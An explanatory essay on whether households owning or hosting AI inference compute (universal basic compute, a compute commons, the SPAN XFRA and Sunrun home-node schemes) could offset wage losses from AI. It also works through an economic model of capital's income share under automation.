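# Spreading ownership of inference compute as a remedy for labor displacement

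## What would it mean for households to own inference compute?

Inference compute is the chips that run trained artificial intelligence (AI) models, together with the power, cooling and network connection they need. Most of it is in data centers, and a few very large companies own much of that. When an AI system takes over paid work, some of the money that used to go to wages goes to the owners of this hardware instead. Some proposals would therefore let households or communities own some of the machines or hold a claim on their earnings. In these proposals, "ownership" can mean any of at least five arrangements, which leave a household in very different positions when the machines are idle.

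### Models, chips and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a program that applies them to text. The program reads text and predicts the next token, a small unit that is often a word or part of one. (In English, 1,000 tokens is about 750 words.) It then adds that token to the text and runs again, so a one-page answer takes several hundred passes through the model. Companies that sell access to models usually charge per million tokens, counting both the tokens the customer sends and the tokens the model produces. Someone who owns an inference machine would therefore be selling tokens, unless they rent the machine out by the hour.

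GPUs, or graphics processing units, do most of this work. Engineers designed them for video games, but they suit models because they perform many multiplications at once. A GPU's memory matters as much as its speed, because the weights must stay in memory while the model runs. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, which takes thirteen 80-gigabyte data center GPUs wired closely together.

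Training produces a model's weights. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the program measures how wrong each prediction was and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers of the largest models spread this work over many thousands of chips, which have to combine their adjustments before the next step, so one slow connection delays all the chips. Training centers therefore have special networks thousands of times faster than home broadband. Researchers have trained modest models over the ordinary internet by letting the machines combine their adjustments less often, but frontier models, the most capable of their day, are still trained on tightly linked clusters.

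Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers or actions, does not have this problem. The weights no longer change, and each customer's request is independent of the others, so any machine that holds a full copy of the weights can answer requests on its own. A thousand machines in separate garages could do this if a service sent each request to an idle machine.

A household can run a model on its own machine only if the model fits and the owner can get the weights, which some developers publish and others keep in their own data centers. A home machine also competes on price with data centers, which cut their costs by processing many users' requests together.

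### How wages become income from capital

Economists divide national income into a labor share, which goes to people for their work (wages, salaries and benefits), and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets (profits, interest and rent). The split is a little unclear for the self-employed, whose earnings pay for both their time and their equipment.

A small example shows how displacement, the loss of paid work to machines, moves income from workers to owners. Suppose a translation agency takes in $100,000 a year, pays its translators $70,000 and has $30,000 left for its owners. It then switches to an AI model, which costs $5,000 a year in token charges, and keeps one translator part-time for $15,000 to check the output. If the agency's prices stay the same, wages fall from $70,000 to $15,000 and the owners' income rises from $30,000 to $80,000.

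But prices may well fall. If rival agencies do the same thing and competition cuts the bill for the same translations to $40,000, customers save $60,000 and the agency's owners keep $20,000, less than they started with. The seller of inference collects $5,000 either way, and has to pay for chips, electricity and perhaps a model license out of that. So a household that owns inference compute has a claim on a share of the $5,000, but not on the $55,000 of lost wages, most of which went to the agency's owners in the first case and to its customers in the second. Anyone who proposes to replace lost wages with income from inference compute has to explain why inference would receive a large share of the money.

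At an investors' conference in March 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He also described new startups that put their money into computing power and avoid hiring. Yet OpenAI's stated goal is to make AI "too cheap to meter". Very cheap inference would benefit everyone who buys it but hurt households that depend on selling it for income.

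Displacement also doesn't have to lower a whole country's labor share. Translators may find other work at similar pay, and cheaper services may lead firms to expand and hire. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) weighs displacement against this hiring and judges the net result still uncertain.

### How far displacement has gone

So far, very little labor displacement is visible across whole economies. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the US payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in less exposed occupations grew about 10%. The paper reports this as a 19% gap, because 89 is 19%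 less than 110. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and much less from layoffs. It appears mostly where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. Base pay has hardly changed.

French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts, the standard form of secure job in France. By March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% below their November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% below it in the least exposed. The shortfall in the most exposed occupations is about 75,000 hires a year. But young people in those occupations also left or lost permanent jobs 23%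 less often, so the drop in hiring partly reflects fewer people changing jobs. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Economists at the Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, again because people out of work had more trouble finding a job, with little difference in how often workers lost or left one. That starting date, three years before ChatGPT, makes it harder to attribute the rise to AI. Statistics Canada has been consistently more skeptical. Its January study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew through December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. The agency's newer study, from the autumn, looks at young people, and MoneySense reported its main result under the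 headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

Whether AI caused the American gap is disputed, and the main rival explanation is remote work. AI can do largely the same jobs that people can do from home, and firms may have become less willing to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Each factor alone predicts the fall in junior hiring. The trade publication HRD reported in *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* that once Lambert and Schindler separated the two, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared.

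Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, find that the gap in their data remains when they control for remote work and when they exclude technology firms. They also note that it kept widening through mid-2026, which a one-time move to remote work does not easily explain. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that their payroll sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

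Norway should be a good place to look for AI's effect on jobs, since 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable.

AI probably accounts for some of the American gap, but nobody has shown how much. If the pattern in the payroll data is right, the people losing out are mostly in their early twenties and were never hired. They have no layoff notice to support a compensation claim, and few people that age have the savings to buy inference hardware.

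### Five meanings of ownership

Take a couple with $10,000 in savings and a garage. One of them drives a bus. The other translates commercial documents and has lost $25,000 a year of that work to AI. Suppose also that an inference machine costs $10,000 and, when it has customers, brings in $2,000 a year after electricity. (These are round numbers for the arithmetic, not estimates of what a real machine earns.)

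The couple's simplest option is to buy the machine and hold legal title to it. They then keep the whole $2,000 a year, and would recover the $10,000 price after five such years. If no customers come, they bear the whole loss, less whatever the machine sells for secondhand. If they borrowed the $10,000, they must still repay the loan. In return for taking this risk, they decide what the machine runs. They can sell tokens from a published model, use the machine for the translator's remaining clients, or switch it off. If they rent it out through an online marketplace, the renter chooses the job, but the couple can still withdraw the machine.

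The couple could instead join a cooperative, a business that its members own together. Say 200 households put in $10,000 each and the cooperative buys 200 machines. If one machine sits idle, the couple lose $50 of their stake instead of the $10,000 they would have lost by owning it alone. Pooling protects them against a breakdown or a bad customer, but not against a general fall in the price of inference, which affects all 200 machines at once. In that case they can still lose their whole stake, though normally no more than that. Members usually have one vote each, whatever their stake, and elect a board that chooses the work, so the couple can be outvoted if they object to a customer.

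Owning shares in a company or an investment fund requires less of the couple. They spend the $10,000 on stock in a firm that owns data centers, and managers decide what the machines run. If the machines earn nothing, the stock price falls and the couple lose money in proportion to their holding. Shareholders vote by the number of shares, so $10,000 buys practically no influence. The firm probably has other businesses too, so its stock may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to inference.

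A public fund that gives every citizen a claim is a variant of this, with the large difference that the couple pay nothing to join. In a bad year they receive no payment but keep their savings, and the public treasury, which their taxes help fund, takes the loss.

Under the fourth meaning, the couple have a right to an amount of computing, such as 1,000 GPU-hours a year, instead of owning a machine. Universal basic compute would give everyone such an allotment to use, sell or donate. The couple's allotment would sell for $2,000 at $2 an hour, or $500 at 50 cents. If nobody wants to buy, they get no money, but the translator can still use the hours, and the supplier bears the cost of the hardware. The couple choose what to run, within the supplier's rules, while the supplier chooses the chips and often which models are available. The unit in which the law or contract states the right matters,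 because an hour on next year's GPU yields more tokens than an hour on this year's. A right to hours therefore grows in practical terms, unlike a right to a fixed number of tokens.

Hosting is ownership only in a loose sense. A company puts its own machine in the couple's garage and pays them, say, $100 a month. The company decides what the machine runs and takes the loss if it earns nothing, at least until it can remove the machine and stop paying under the contract. The couple keep their $10,000 but put up with the noise and heat, and they need to check who pays for electricity under the contract. The fee is rent for a garage and a power connection, so a household without suitable property has nothing to offer. If AI takes over far more paid work and the price of inference doubles, the translator may lose the remaining clients too, and the fee will still be $100 a month.

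## What has been proposed, and who would own what?

People who want to spread inference compute mostly promise ownership, but the companies putting AI hardware into homes mostly want households to host it. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of the world's AI computing, and a Washington think tank wants towns near data centers to have an "ownership stake" in them. Neither idea has gone beyond interviews and essays. SPAN and Sunrun, two American home energy companies, have run a few test machines. They plan to control the machines and sell the output themselves, while households would get lower bills or a payment.

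### Universal basic compute

For years Altman's answer to job losses from AI was a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. He backed an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, he wondered whether computing power might be a better thing to hand out than cash. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he imagined that "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. (GPT-7 was a hypothetical future model, and OpenAI was selling GPT-4 at the time.) Altman described having a slice as owning part of the productivity.

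Under this proposal, a household would have a right to an amount of computing but would own neither a machine nor stock in OpenAI. Altman did not say how large a slice would be, who would pay for the hardware or who could withdraw the right. Because OpenAI controls the weights of its models, it would presumably decide what people may do with their slices and when to retire GPT-7. TechSpot objected to this control. A Slashdot commenter compared Altman's interest in the idea with the farm lobby's interest in welfare programs, which spend public money on farm products.

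The word "slice" also doesn't specify what people would be able to sell. Each person could get a fixed fraction of OpenAI's capacity, in which case the slice would grow whenever the company built another data center. They could instead get a fixed number of GPT-7 tokens, which would probably lose most of their resale value when GPT-8 came out.

Altman returned to the subject in July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He said he had come to doubt that monthly checks would be good for people and would rather they had "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that they take part in something that grows in value (quoted in Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*). He suggested setting aside part of the world's AI capacity and dividing it equally among the world's eight billion people, who could use, sell or pool their allotments.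 He called this a "crazy idea" (eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*).

He put the allotment at a trillion tokens per person. At $1 per million tokens, that would be worth $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion in total, about 70 times what the whole world produces in a year. The number therefore can't be a serious estimate at anything like that price. The price would also fall, because few people have a personal use for a trillion tokens, nearly everyone would want to sell, and the buyers would be companies that could also buy directly from the AI developers.

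Altman wants people to hold something that gains value over time, but a fixed allotment of tokens would sell for less and less if OpenAI reached its goal of very cheap AI. Stock in AI companies has less of this problem, because a company can sell many more tokens as the price falls. Altman's later position fits his aim better. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026) reports that by April 2026 he was calling for a national wealth fund and taxes on robots. Such a fund would give citizens a claim on investments but no particular right to computing.

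### The compute commons

The "ownership stake" proposal comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Navin Girishankar, who leads its work on economic security and technology, wrote the essay. He calls the plan an "AI Homestead", after the Homestead Act of 1862, under which the US government transferred 270 million acres of public land to settlers. Most of the plan covers measures such as training vouchers, easier transfer of occupational licenses between states, tax breaks for small firms that use AI, and rights over personal data. Its hardware component is a "compute commons".

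Under this proposal, a company that wants major federal permits or support for a data center would have to contribute part of its computing capacity to a local pool. Local entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could then buy time from the pool at below-market rates. Girishankar thinks communities have the bargaining power to get this, because local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects in one quarter of 2025. He also thinks the need is growing, because five hyperscalers control about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024.

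What Girishankar calls an ownership stake is a right to buy GPU-hours at a discount. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 on the open market and $1 from the pool. A small design firm that needs 1,000 hours a year saves $1,000. The translator from the earlier example might save too, if she runs her own business and the pool admits her. Her husband, a bus driver, gets nothing because he has no use for GPU-hours, and the pool would surely have to forbid him to resell them at the market price. Nobody in the town receives a share of the data center's profits or can sell a stake in it.

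The essay's historical comparisons support the same conclusion. The government gave American railroads land, and in return they carried the mail at regulated rates. The public got cheaper mail, but shareholders still owned the railroads. The Homestead Act was much more generous, since a settler who farmed a plot for five years received title to it and could sell it.

The commons might work well as a way to give small businesses and schools access to AI. Girishankar does not specify how much capacity a company would contribute, how far below the market price it would charge or how long the obligation would last. Even on generous terms, the commons would do little for someone who has lost wages and needs money. It would also help only places that have data centers, which may not be the places where AI takes over the most work.

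### How an XFRA node works

The most detailed commercial plan is XFRA, which would attach a small data center to the outside of a house. SPAN, which makes "smart" electrical panels, announced it in April with the chipmaker Nvidia (SPAN, 2026). Arch Rao, SPAN's founder and chief executive, and Chris Lander, the vice president in charge of XFRA, describe the system in *XFRA White Paper*.

The plan relies on most houses having a bigger power connection than they use. Lander gives the figures in Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* Most newer American single-family homes have a 200-amp connection but typically draw about 80 amps at their peak. If SPAN keeps another 40 amps in reserve, 80 are left for a node, which at full power draws about 12.5 kilowatts, or about 52 amps at the 240 volts of an American house.

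SPAN's panel replaces the ordinary breaker box. It measures the current on each circuit and can reduce or cut off particular loads, so it can keep the house and the node from drawing too much power together. A whole-house battery covers short peaks and gives the node time to shut down in a power cut. Some homes would also have solar panels.

The computing happens in a liquid-cooled cabinet about the size of an air conditioner. Rao and Lander describe a "compute module" with 8 GPUs, and a node can have one or more modules, so the 16 GPUs that Scientific American reports would be two modules. The GPUs are Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 server cards, which have 96 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen of them have 1,536 gigabytes, enough in principle to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, although data moves between these cards more slowly than between the most expensive data center GPUs.

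SPAN, rather than the household, sells the node's computing to AI cloud providers and similar companies. Its scheduling software assigns each job to a house based on how quickly the customer needs a response, which GPUs are free and how much power each house can spare. If a house loses power, the software moves that node's jobs to other houses, and the family can use what remains in the battery. SPAN can also shut nodes down when the local grid is under strain.

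SPAN tells homeowners that they keep control of their energy use, which is true most of the time, but in the white paper the node has a high priority. When household demand peaks, the system keeps the node running by drawing on the battery, and in extreme cases by temporarily cutting back "non-critical flexible loads like EV charging". The family's electric car might then charge more slowly so that SPAN's customers can keep using the GPUs. Lander told Scientific American that SPAN can also slow down or move jobs that aren't urgent. In practice, that may usually be enough to avoid cutting back the household's own use.

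Homes with spare electrical capacity today may not have it in ten years. Jonathan Koomey, a longtime researcher on data center energy, told Scientific American that households will need more of their connection as they switch to electric cars, heating and hot water. A family that hosts a node and later buys a heat pump may find the two competing for the same capacity. Rich Brown, who spent more than 30 years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was more worried about the neighborhood grid. Utilities build local lines on the assumption that households use power at different times. Nodes that run around the clock would add demand when it is usually low and might create new peaks, and other customers could have to help pay for stronger lines.

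### What the host pays and receives

SPAN has described its deal with households in several ways. Rao and Lander write that SPAN installs everything "at no cost to homeowners" and pays them a monthly rental, which cuts their energy and broadband bills to a fraction of the usual amount. In its launch announcement, SPAN promised fixed, discounted rates for electricity and internet. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Startups are installing tiny data centers in people’s homes* that the host pays SPAN a flat fee of about $150 a month, and SPAN essentially pays the electricity and internet bills. Scientific American also reports a flat fee, but adds that hosts earn compensation based on how much computing and energy the network uses.

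These accounts are consistent if the deal has two parts. The first is the flat fee. A family whose electricity and internet normally cost $240 a month would pay $150 and save $90, whether the node was busy or idle. The "rental" in the white paper would then probably be the same subsidy, described from SPAN's side. The second part would be an additional payment linked to use, but SPAN has not committed to it. In its published answers to customers' questions, SPAN writes only that the benefits "may" include host compensation, and that details will vary by community and are still in development.

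Buyers of new homes might still pay for some of the equipment that SPAN describes as "at no cost". In the same answers, SPAN writes that they "will see the price of XFRA included in the price of their home", so they could pay through the mortgage without getting a separate bill. PulteGroup, SPAN's partner and one of the largest American homebuilders, said at the launch that XFRA can help reduce building costs. If so, the saving goes to the company first, and buyers benefit only if PulteGroup charges less for the house.

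Electricity is the term a host should check most carefully. A node at full power uses about ten times as much electricity as the average American household, which costs roughly $1,550 a month at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. SPAN clearly intends to pay this, since the flat fee would make no sense otherwise. But the node draws its power from the household's side of the meter. If the utility account stays in the family's name and SPAN goes bankrupt, the utility may well send the last bill to the family.

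### Who holds title, and who lives in the house?

SPAN does not state in its white paper or its answers to customers who legally owns the node. The evidence points strongly to SPAN or to investors who finance it. SPAN calls the residents "hosts" and pays them rental, which is what one pays for space for one's own machine. SPAN also finds the customers, collects the revenue and can lock the node remotely if someone removes it. Price is another clue. Sixteen of these GPUs cost well over $100,000, and a builder could hardly add that to the price of an ordinary house without anyone noticing. The panel and the battery are different. They are part of the house's electrical system, and SPAN tells home buyers that they will "get" them, so these may well belong to whoever owns the house. (SPAN's list of what buyers get also includes the compute node, which is one reason a clear statement about title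 would help.)

The owner of the house may not live in it. SPAN plans a first trial in 100 homes, and Rao and Lander describe the partner as "a leading build-to-rent company", which means it builds houses to rent out. The white paper otherwise refers to homeowners, and SPAN's other statements mention PulteGroup and buyers of new homes, so some of the trial homes may be for sale. In a rented house, the landlord would own the panel and battery and would probably sign the agreement with SPAN. The tenants would live next to the node and might get the cheaper electricity, but they would have no asset to keep when they moved out. If the bills were $90 a month lower, the landlord could also ask for $90 more in rent.

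### Sunrun's pilot

Sunrun installs solar panels and batteries, and owns many of the systems on its customers' roofs. On July 8, 2026, it announced a pilot that puts AI machines into homes that already have its equipment. Utility Dive describes these nodes as about the size of a small desktop computer, so each must be far less powerful than SPAN's cabinet. According to Sunrun's sign-up page, *AI is Outgrowing the Grid*, the company installs, monitors, updates and maintains the node, and decides when and how it runs. On the same page, Sunrun suggests that the program helps to put "average Americans in charge" of the growing demand for AI, although the host decides only whether to take part.

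Sunrun also handles the money, selling the computing capacity to business customers and paying homeowners to host the hardware, according to Electrek's *Sunrun wants to pay you*. TMTPost's *美国光伏巨头进军“卖算力”赛道*, a Chinese news item, describes this as households selling computing power, and reports chief executive Mary Powell's remark that they might make hundreds of dollars a month. Unlike a seller, however, a host doesn't keep the proceeds or learn the price customers pay, only what Sunrun will pay for hosting.

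Sunrun discloses even that amount only before enrollment. It has not published the pilot's size, its budget or the terms on which either side can leave. Forkast (2026) complained in July that there were no public specifications for the GPUs, cooling or network connection, and no named customers, which makes it hard for a homeowner to judge the offer. Sunrun's stock still rose about 7% in premarket trading on the day of the announcement.

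In September, Sunrun and SPAN agreed to combine solar panels and batteries with AI computing in newly built communities (Corbit, 2026, *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities*). The builder and the two companies could settle most of the terms before the first resident moves in.

### What exists so far

Very little of this had reached households by late 2026. SPAN has in-house prototypes with paying customers and has installed some nodes in Northern California. Rao and Lander planned the 100-home trial for early in the third quarter, and Scientific American later reported that it would take place in the southwestern US in the fall. In early December there was still no public sign that it had started. The full trial would total about 1.25 megawatts, a little over 1% of the capacity of a medium-sized data center. SPAN's target for 2027 is more than a gigawatt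 a year, or about 80,000 homes at 12.5 kilowatts each.

Sunrun completed a proof of concept before the July announcement, according to TechInformed, and expected to finish the pilot "over the coming months". Sunrun has published no results, and neither company has published figures for what it has paid any household.

The British company Heata operates on a smaller scale but has more results to report. It attaches servers to hot-water cylinders, so that the heat from cloud computing jobs warms the household's water. Rogelberg reports that it has installed units in about 100 homes and, by its own account, saved them about $55,000 on energy bills, or roughly $550 per home since they joined. Heata's servers do general cloud computing and are much less powerful than a rack of GPUs, so these savings are a poor guide to what AI hosting might pay. But about 100 households have agreed to host a computer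 in return for heat rather than cash.

### Why the companies offer hosting

The table compares the plans. Where the people behind a plan have not published a term, the table gives the most likely reading or leaves the term open.

| Plan | What the household holds | Who pays for the computing hardware | Who sets the price | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute | A right to computing, which it can use or sell | Open | The resale market | Open |
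| Compute commons | Discounted access, mainly for local firms and schools | The data center's owner | Probably the permit's terms | Probably the government, for new permits |
| XFRA | A hosting deal, perhaps with a panel and battery | Apparently SPAN or its investors | SPAN | Terms not published |
| Sunrun's pilot | A hosting deal | Apparently Sunrun | Sunrun | Terms not published |

None of the four would make a household the owner of a machine that earns money. (Members of some small cooperatives and cryptocurrency networks do own their machines.) The companies have reasonable grounds for this. Few families could buy an XFRA node, and those that could would be risking a lot of money on a machine that loses value quickly. A household that hosts a node pays nothing for the GPUs and gets a predictable bill and a battery for power cuts. SPAN and its investors take the loss if customers don't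 come, a risk that Rao and Lander themselves list. They ask whether buyers will commit to prices that "support a durable business", and whether SPAN can service thousands of scattered machines at a reasonable cost. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who is convinced that the technology works, suspects that repairing machines and moving jobs between homes will cost more than SPAN expects. A family that had put its savings into a node would have to worry about those costs, whereas a host might lose only a discount.

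SPAN and Sunrun designed these schemes to get around the shortage of grid connections, not to replace wages. Upgrading a substation for a 100-megawatt data center takes four to seven years in most of the US. Rao told an interviewer that SPAN could install the same capacity in 8,000 homes in six months, at about a fifth of the construction cost. SPAN needs only a power connection and some outdoor space from each household. It pays for those, and has no commercial reason to give away a share of the GPUs as well.

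It may not need houses for long, either. Benjamin Lee, a computer architect at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that inference should move closer to users, but thinks a 20-megawatt data center, which has the capacity of 1,600 XFRA nodes, could help the grid about as much as nodes in homes. He also considers valuable chips more exposed to theft and hacking in private homes than in a data center. If buyers of computing agree with him, the hosts will lose their discounts and have no machine to sell or put to another use.

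Hosting also favors people who have a suitable house. SPAN is starting with new homes and Sunrun with its 1.1 million solar and battery customers. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, estimated for Rogelberg's article that only 30% to 40% of homes may be suitable for mini data centers or servers, given technical limits, unreliable internet and people who don't want one. The payroll data show young people not being hired, and those young people are unlikely to own a suitable house.

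A company could make hosting more like ownership without asking the household for money. Suppose SPAN paid a host 5% of the node's revenue on top of the flat discount. If the node earned $3,000 a month, the host would get $150, and if AI took over more work and that revenue doubled, the host would get $300. If revenue fell to nothing, the host would still have the discount for as long as the contract ran. The payment linked to use that Scientific American describes might work similarly, but use and revenue can move in opposite directions. If the price of a GPU-hour doubled, a host paid a percentage of revenue would get more for each hour, while a host paid by the GPU-hour would not.

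## Why would ownership matter if AI displaces workers?

Owning machines can make up for lost wages only if the owners of machines receive more of the economy's income as people's work loses value. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that this would happen if AI eventually does every job better than people. Wages would then shrink to a negligible part of income, and nearly everything else would go to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots. Incomes would be about as unequal as holdings of that capital. This is a strong argument for giving everyone a share of all capital, but a much weaker one for giving people their own GPUs.

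### A model of equipment and instructions

In the model, producing anything takes physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital is equipment such as buildings, vehicles and factory tools, and the authors count computers and robots in it. Cognitive work is the instructions that tell the equipment what to do, which can come from people or from AI software. In symbols,

$$Y = F(K,\ G(H, AI))$$

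where $Y$ is output, $K$ is physical capital, $H$ is human cognitive work and $AI$ is the work of AI software. The function $G$ combines the human and AI instructions into total cognitive work, $S$, and $F$ combines that with the equipment. An inference machine belongs to $K$, while the weights it runs belong to $AI$. A household that runs a published model on its own GPU therefore owns a little $K$ and no $AI$.

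Equipment and instructions need each other. A van without a driver delivers nothing, and a second driver adds little if there is only one van. The authors offer a standard formula with this property:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha) S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta) AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights between 0 and 1, but the exponents matter more. A negative exponent means production requires both inputs, and a positive one (up to 1) means either input can replace the other. The exponent for equipment and instructions, $\theta$, is always negative. The exponent for people and AI, $\omega$, depends on what AI can do.

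Suppose firms pay for each input roughly according to what an extra unit adds to output. It follows from the second formula that

$$\frac{\text{income of AI}}{\text{income of human work}} = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\left(\frac{AI}{H}\right)^{\omega}$$

The paper predicts that AI work will keep growing faster than human work, so the ratio $AI/H$ will rise without limit. The sign of $\omega$ then determines who gets the money.

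### Tool, partial automation, full automation

If AI remains a tool that needs a person, $\omega$ is negative. With $\omega = -1$ and equal weights, AI that does ten times as much work as people earns a tenth as much as they do, and AI that does a hundred times as much work earns a hundredth. Drafts become almost free, and firms spend their money on the scarce people who can check them. AI's share of income may rise for a while, but it eventually falls toward zero, and workers and equipment owners divide total income in stable proportions.

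Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, and workers move to those it can't do. A hospital might get its scans read for a few cents each, but it would still need nurses, and a growing share of its budget would go to them. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Output grows much more than in the tool case, and AI's high share of income may last longer, but the final division of income is the same.

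Full automation makes $\omega$ positive. With $\omega = 1$ and equal weights, ten times as much AI work earns ten times as much as human work, and the human share goes to zero. But AI software doesn't keep the money either, because it still needs equipment. The first formula gives

$$\frac{\text{income of capital}}{\text{income of cognitive work}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{S}\right)^{\theta}$$

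With $\theta = -1$ and $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the right-hand side is $S/K$. If there are two units of cognitive work for every three of equipment, capital earns 40% of income. If AI raises that to nine units of cognitive work for each unit of equipment, capital earns 90%. Copying a program costs almost nothing, while building a chip or a robot takes materials, energy and time, so equipment becomes the scarce input and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

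This last step works only if AI work keeps outgrowing equipment. But in their baseline, Growiec and colleagues assume that cognitive work and capital grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that would hold capital's share constant at some level below 100%, and the owners of AI software would keep the rest. So the conclusion holds only if software keeps improving faster than factories can build hardware. Software has improved very quickly of late. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* that better software alone raised the output of one type of Nvidia GPU from about 1,000 to about 14,000 tokens per second. No one knows whether such improvement can continue indefinitely.

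### Ten households

In a hypothetical economy, ten households all earn the same wage. One of them owns 70% of the capital, and the other nine split the remaining 30% equally. If capital earns 40% of all income, the rich household gets 28% of the total from its capital (70% of 40%) and 6% from its wage (a tenth of 60%), or 34% altogether. If AI raises capital's share to 90% and ownership stays the same, that household gets 63% from capital and 1% from its wage, or 64%.

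Now suppose the government takes a fifth of everyone's capital and hands it out equally. The rich household keeps 56% of all capital and gets 2% back, so it owns 58%. Its share of income falls from 64% to about 53%.

| Share of all income | Capital earns 40% | Capital earns 90% | Capital earns 90%, a fifth handed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich household | 34% | 64% | 53% |
| Each of the other nine | 7.3% | 4.0% | 5.2% |

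Growiec and colleagues expect full automation to speed up growth, so the nine may still end up with more money than before. For them to get back to their original income, total income would have to rise by 83% without the handout, or by 41% with it.

In the United States, ownership of the kind of capital that seems likely to gain from AI is more unequal than this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that the wealthiest tenth of households own 93% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, while the bottom half own 1%. If the rich household in the example owned 93% of the capital, it would get 85% of all income when capital's share of income was 90%, and 70% after the handout. Trammell and Patel also point out that poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which do little to help AI produce anything.

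The example works because the government gives capital to people who had little. If the couple with $10,000 in savings spend it on an inference machine, they own the same amount of capital in a different form.

### Why token taxes come last

Growiec and colleagues compare several remedies in the same framework. They favor universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal claim on income from capital, usually through shares or a fund. They rank a universal basic income funded by taxes on capital close behind. The two policies have the same immediate effect in the ten-household economy. Taxing capital income at 20% and dividing the revenue equally also leaves the rich household with 53% of all income.

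Under the tax, though, the rich household still owns 70% of the capital and has good reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for a smaller basic income. Lawmakers would also have to keep raising the payment as capital income grew, whereas a claim on a percentage of all capital would grow automatically. The paper calls its prediction about owners' incentives speculative. It also says universal basic capital must bar people from selling their stakes.

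The paper treats a token tax as a tax on the income of AI software, and ranks it last. In the short run it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because fewer people own AI than own capital in general. But in the model, the income of AI software eventually shrinks to almost nothing. If AI software earned 2% of national income, a 20% tax would raise 0.4% of national income, or 0.04% for each of the ten households. If capital earned 90%, the same tax rate would give each household 1.8%.

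Actual token taxes might do better than this. The price of a token also covers the chips and electricity that produce it, so a tax on the price would fall partly on physical capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that taxing tokens people buy for their own use works like a sales tax and suits an economy in which wages are shrinking. They argue that taxing tokens firms use in production discourages useful investment, as does taxing the ownership of computing hardware. Until AI systems absorb much of the economy's output for their own purposes, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption and would tax ordinary returns on capital only as a backup. Trammell and Patel prefer a steep tax on capital, partly because a flat consumption tax would still let a few people own nearly all of it.

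Korinek and Lockwood support universal basic capital, which they define as broad ownership of AI companies, because it works as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares pay modestly, but people still have their wages. The shares pay more if AI takes over most work, which is also when governments lose their usual source of revenue, taxes on labor. Under their formula, the most a government can raise from those taxes falls from 46% of output when capital earns 40% of income to under 10% when capital earns 90%, assuming working hours respond moderately to take-home pay (an elasticity of 0.5).

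### A bigger share for capital, but not for each machine

Capital's share of income can more than double while the return on each dollar of capital stays the same. Take an economy that produces $100 billion a year with $400 billion of capital. If owners get 40% of the output, they earn 10 cents a year on each dollar of capital. Suppose AI later raises output to $1,000 billion a year, and owners get 90% of it but have built up $9,000 billion of capital. They still earn 10 cents on the dollar. A couple with $10,000 of capital would get $1,000 a year in both cases, but a claim on a fixed percentage of all capital would pay 22.5 times as much as before.

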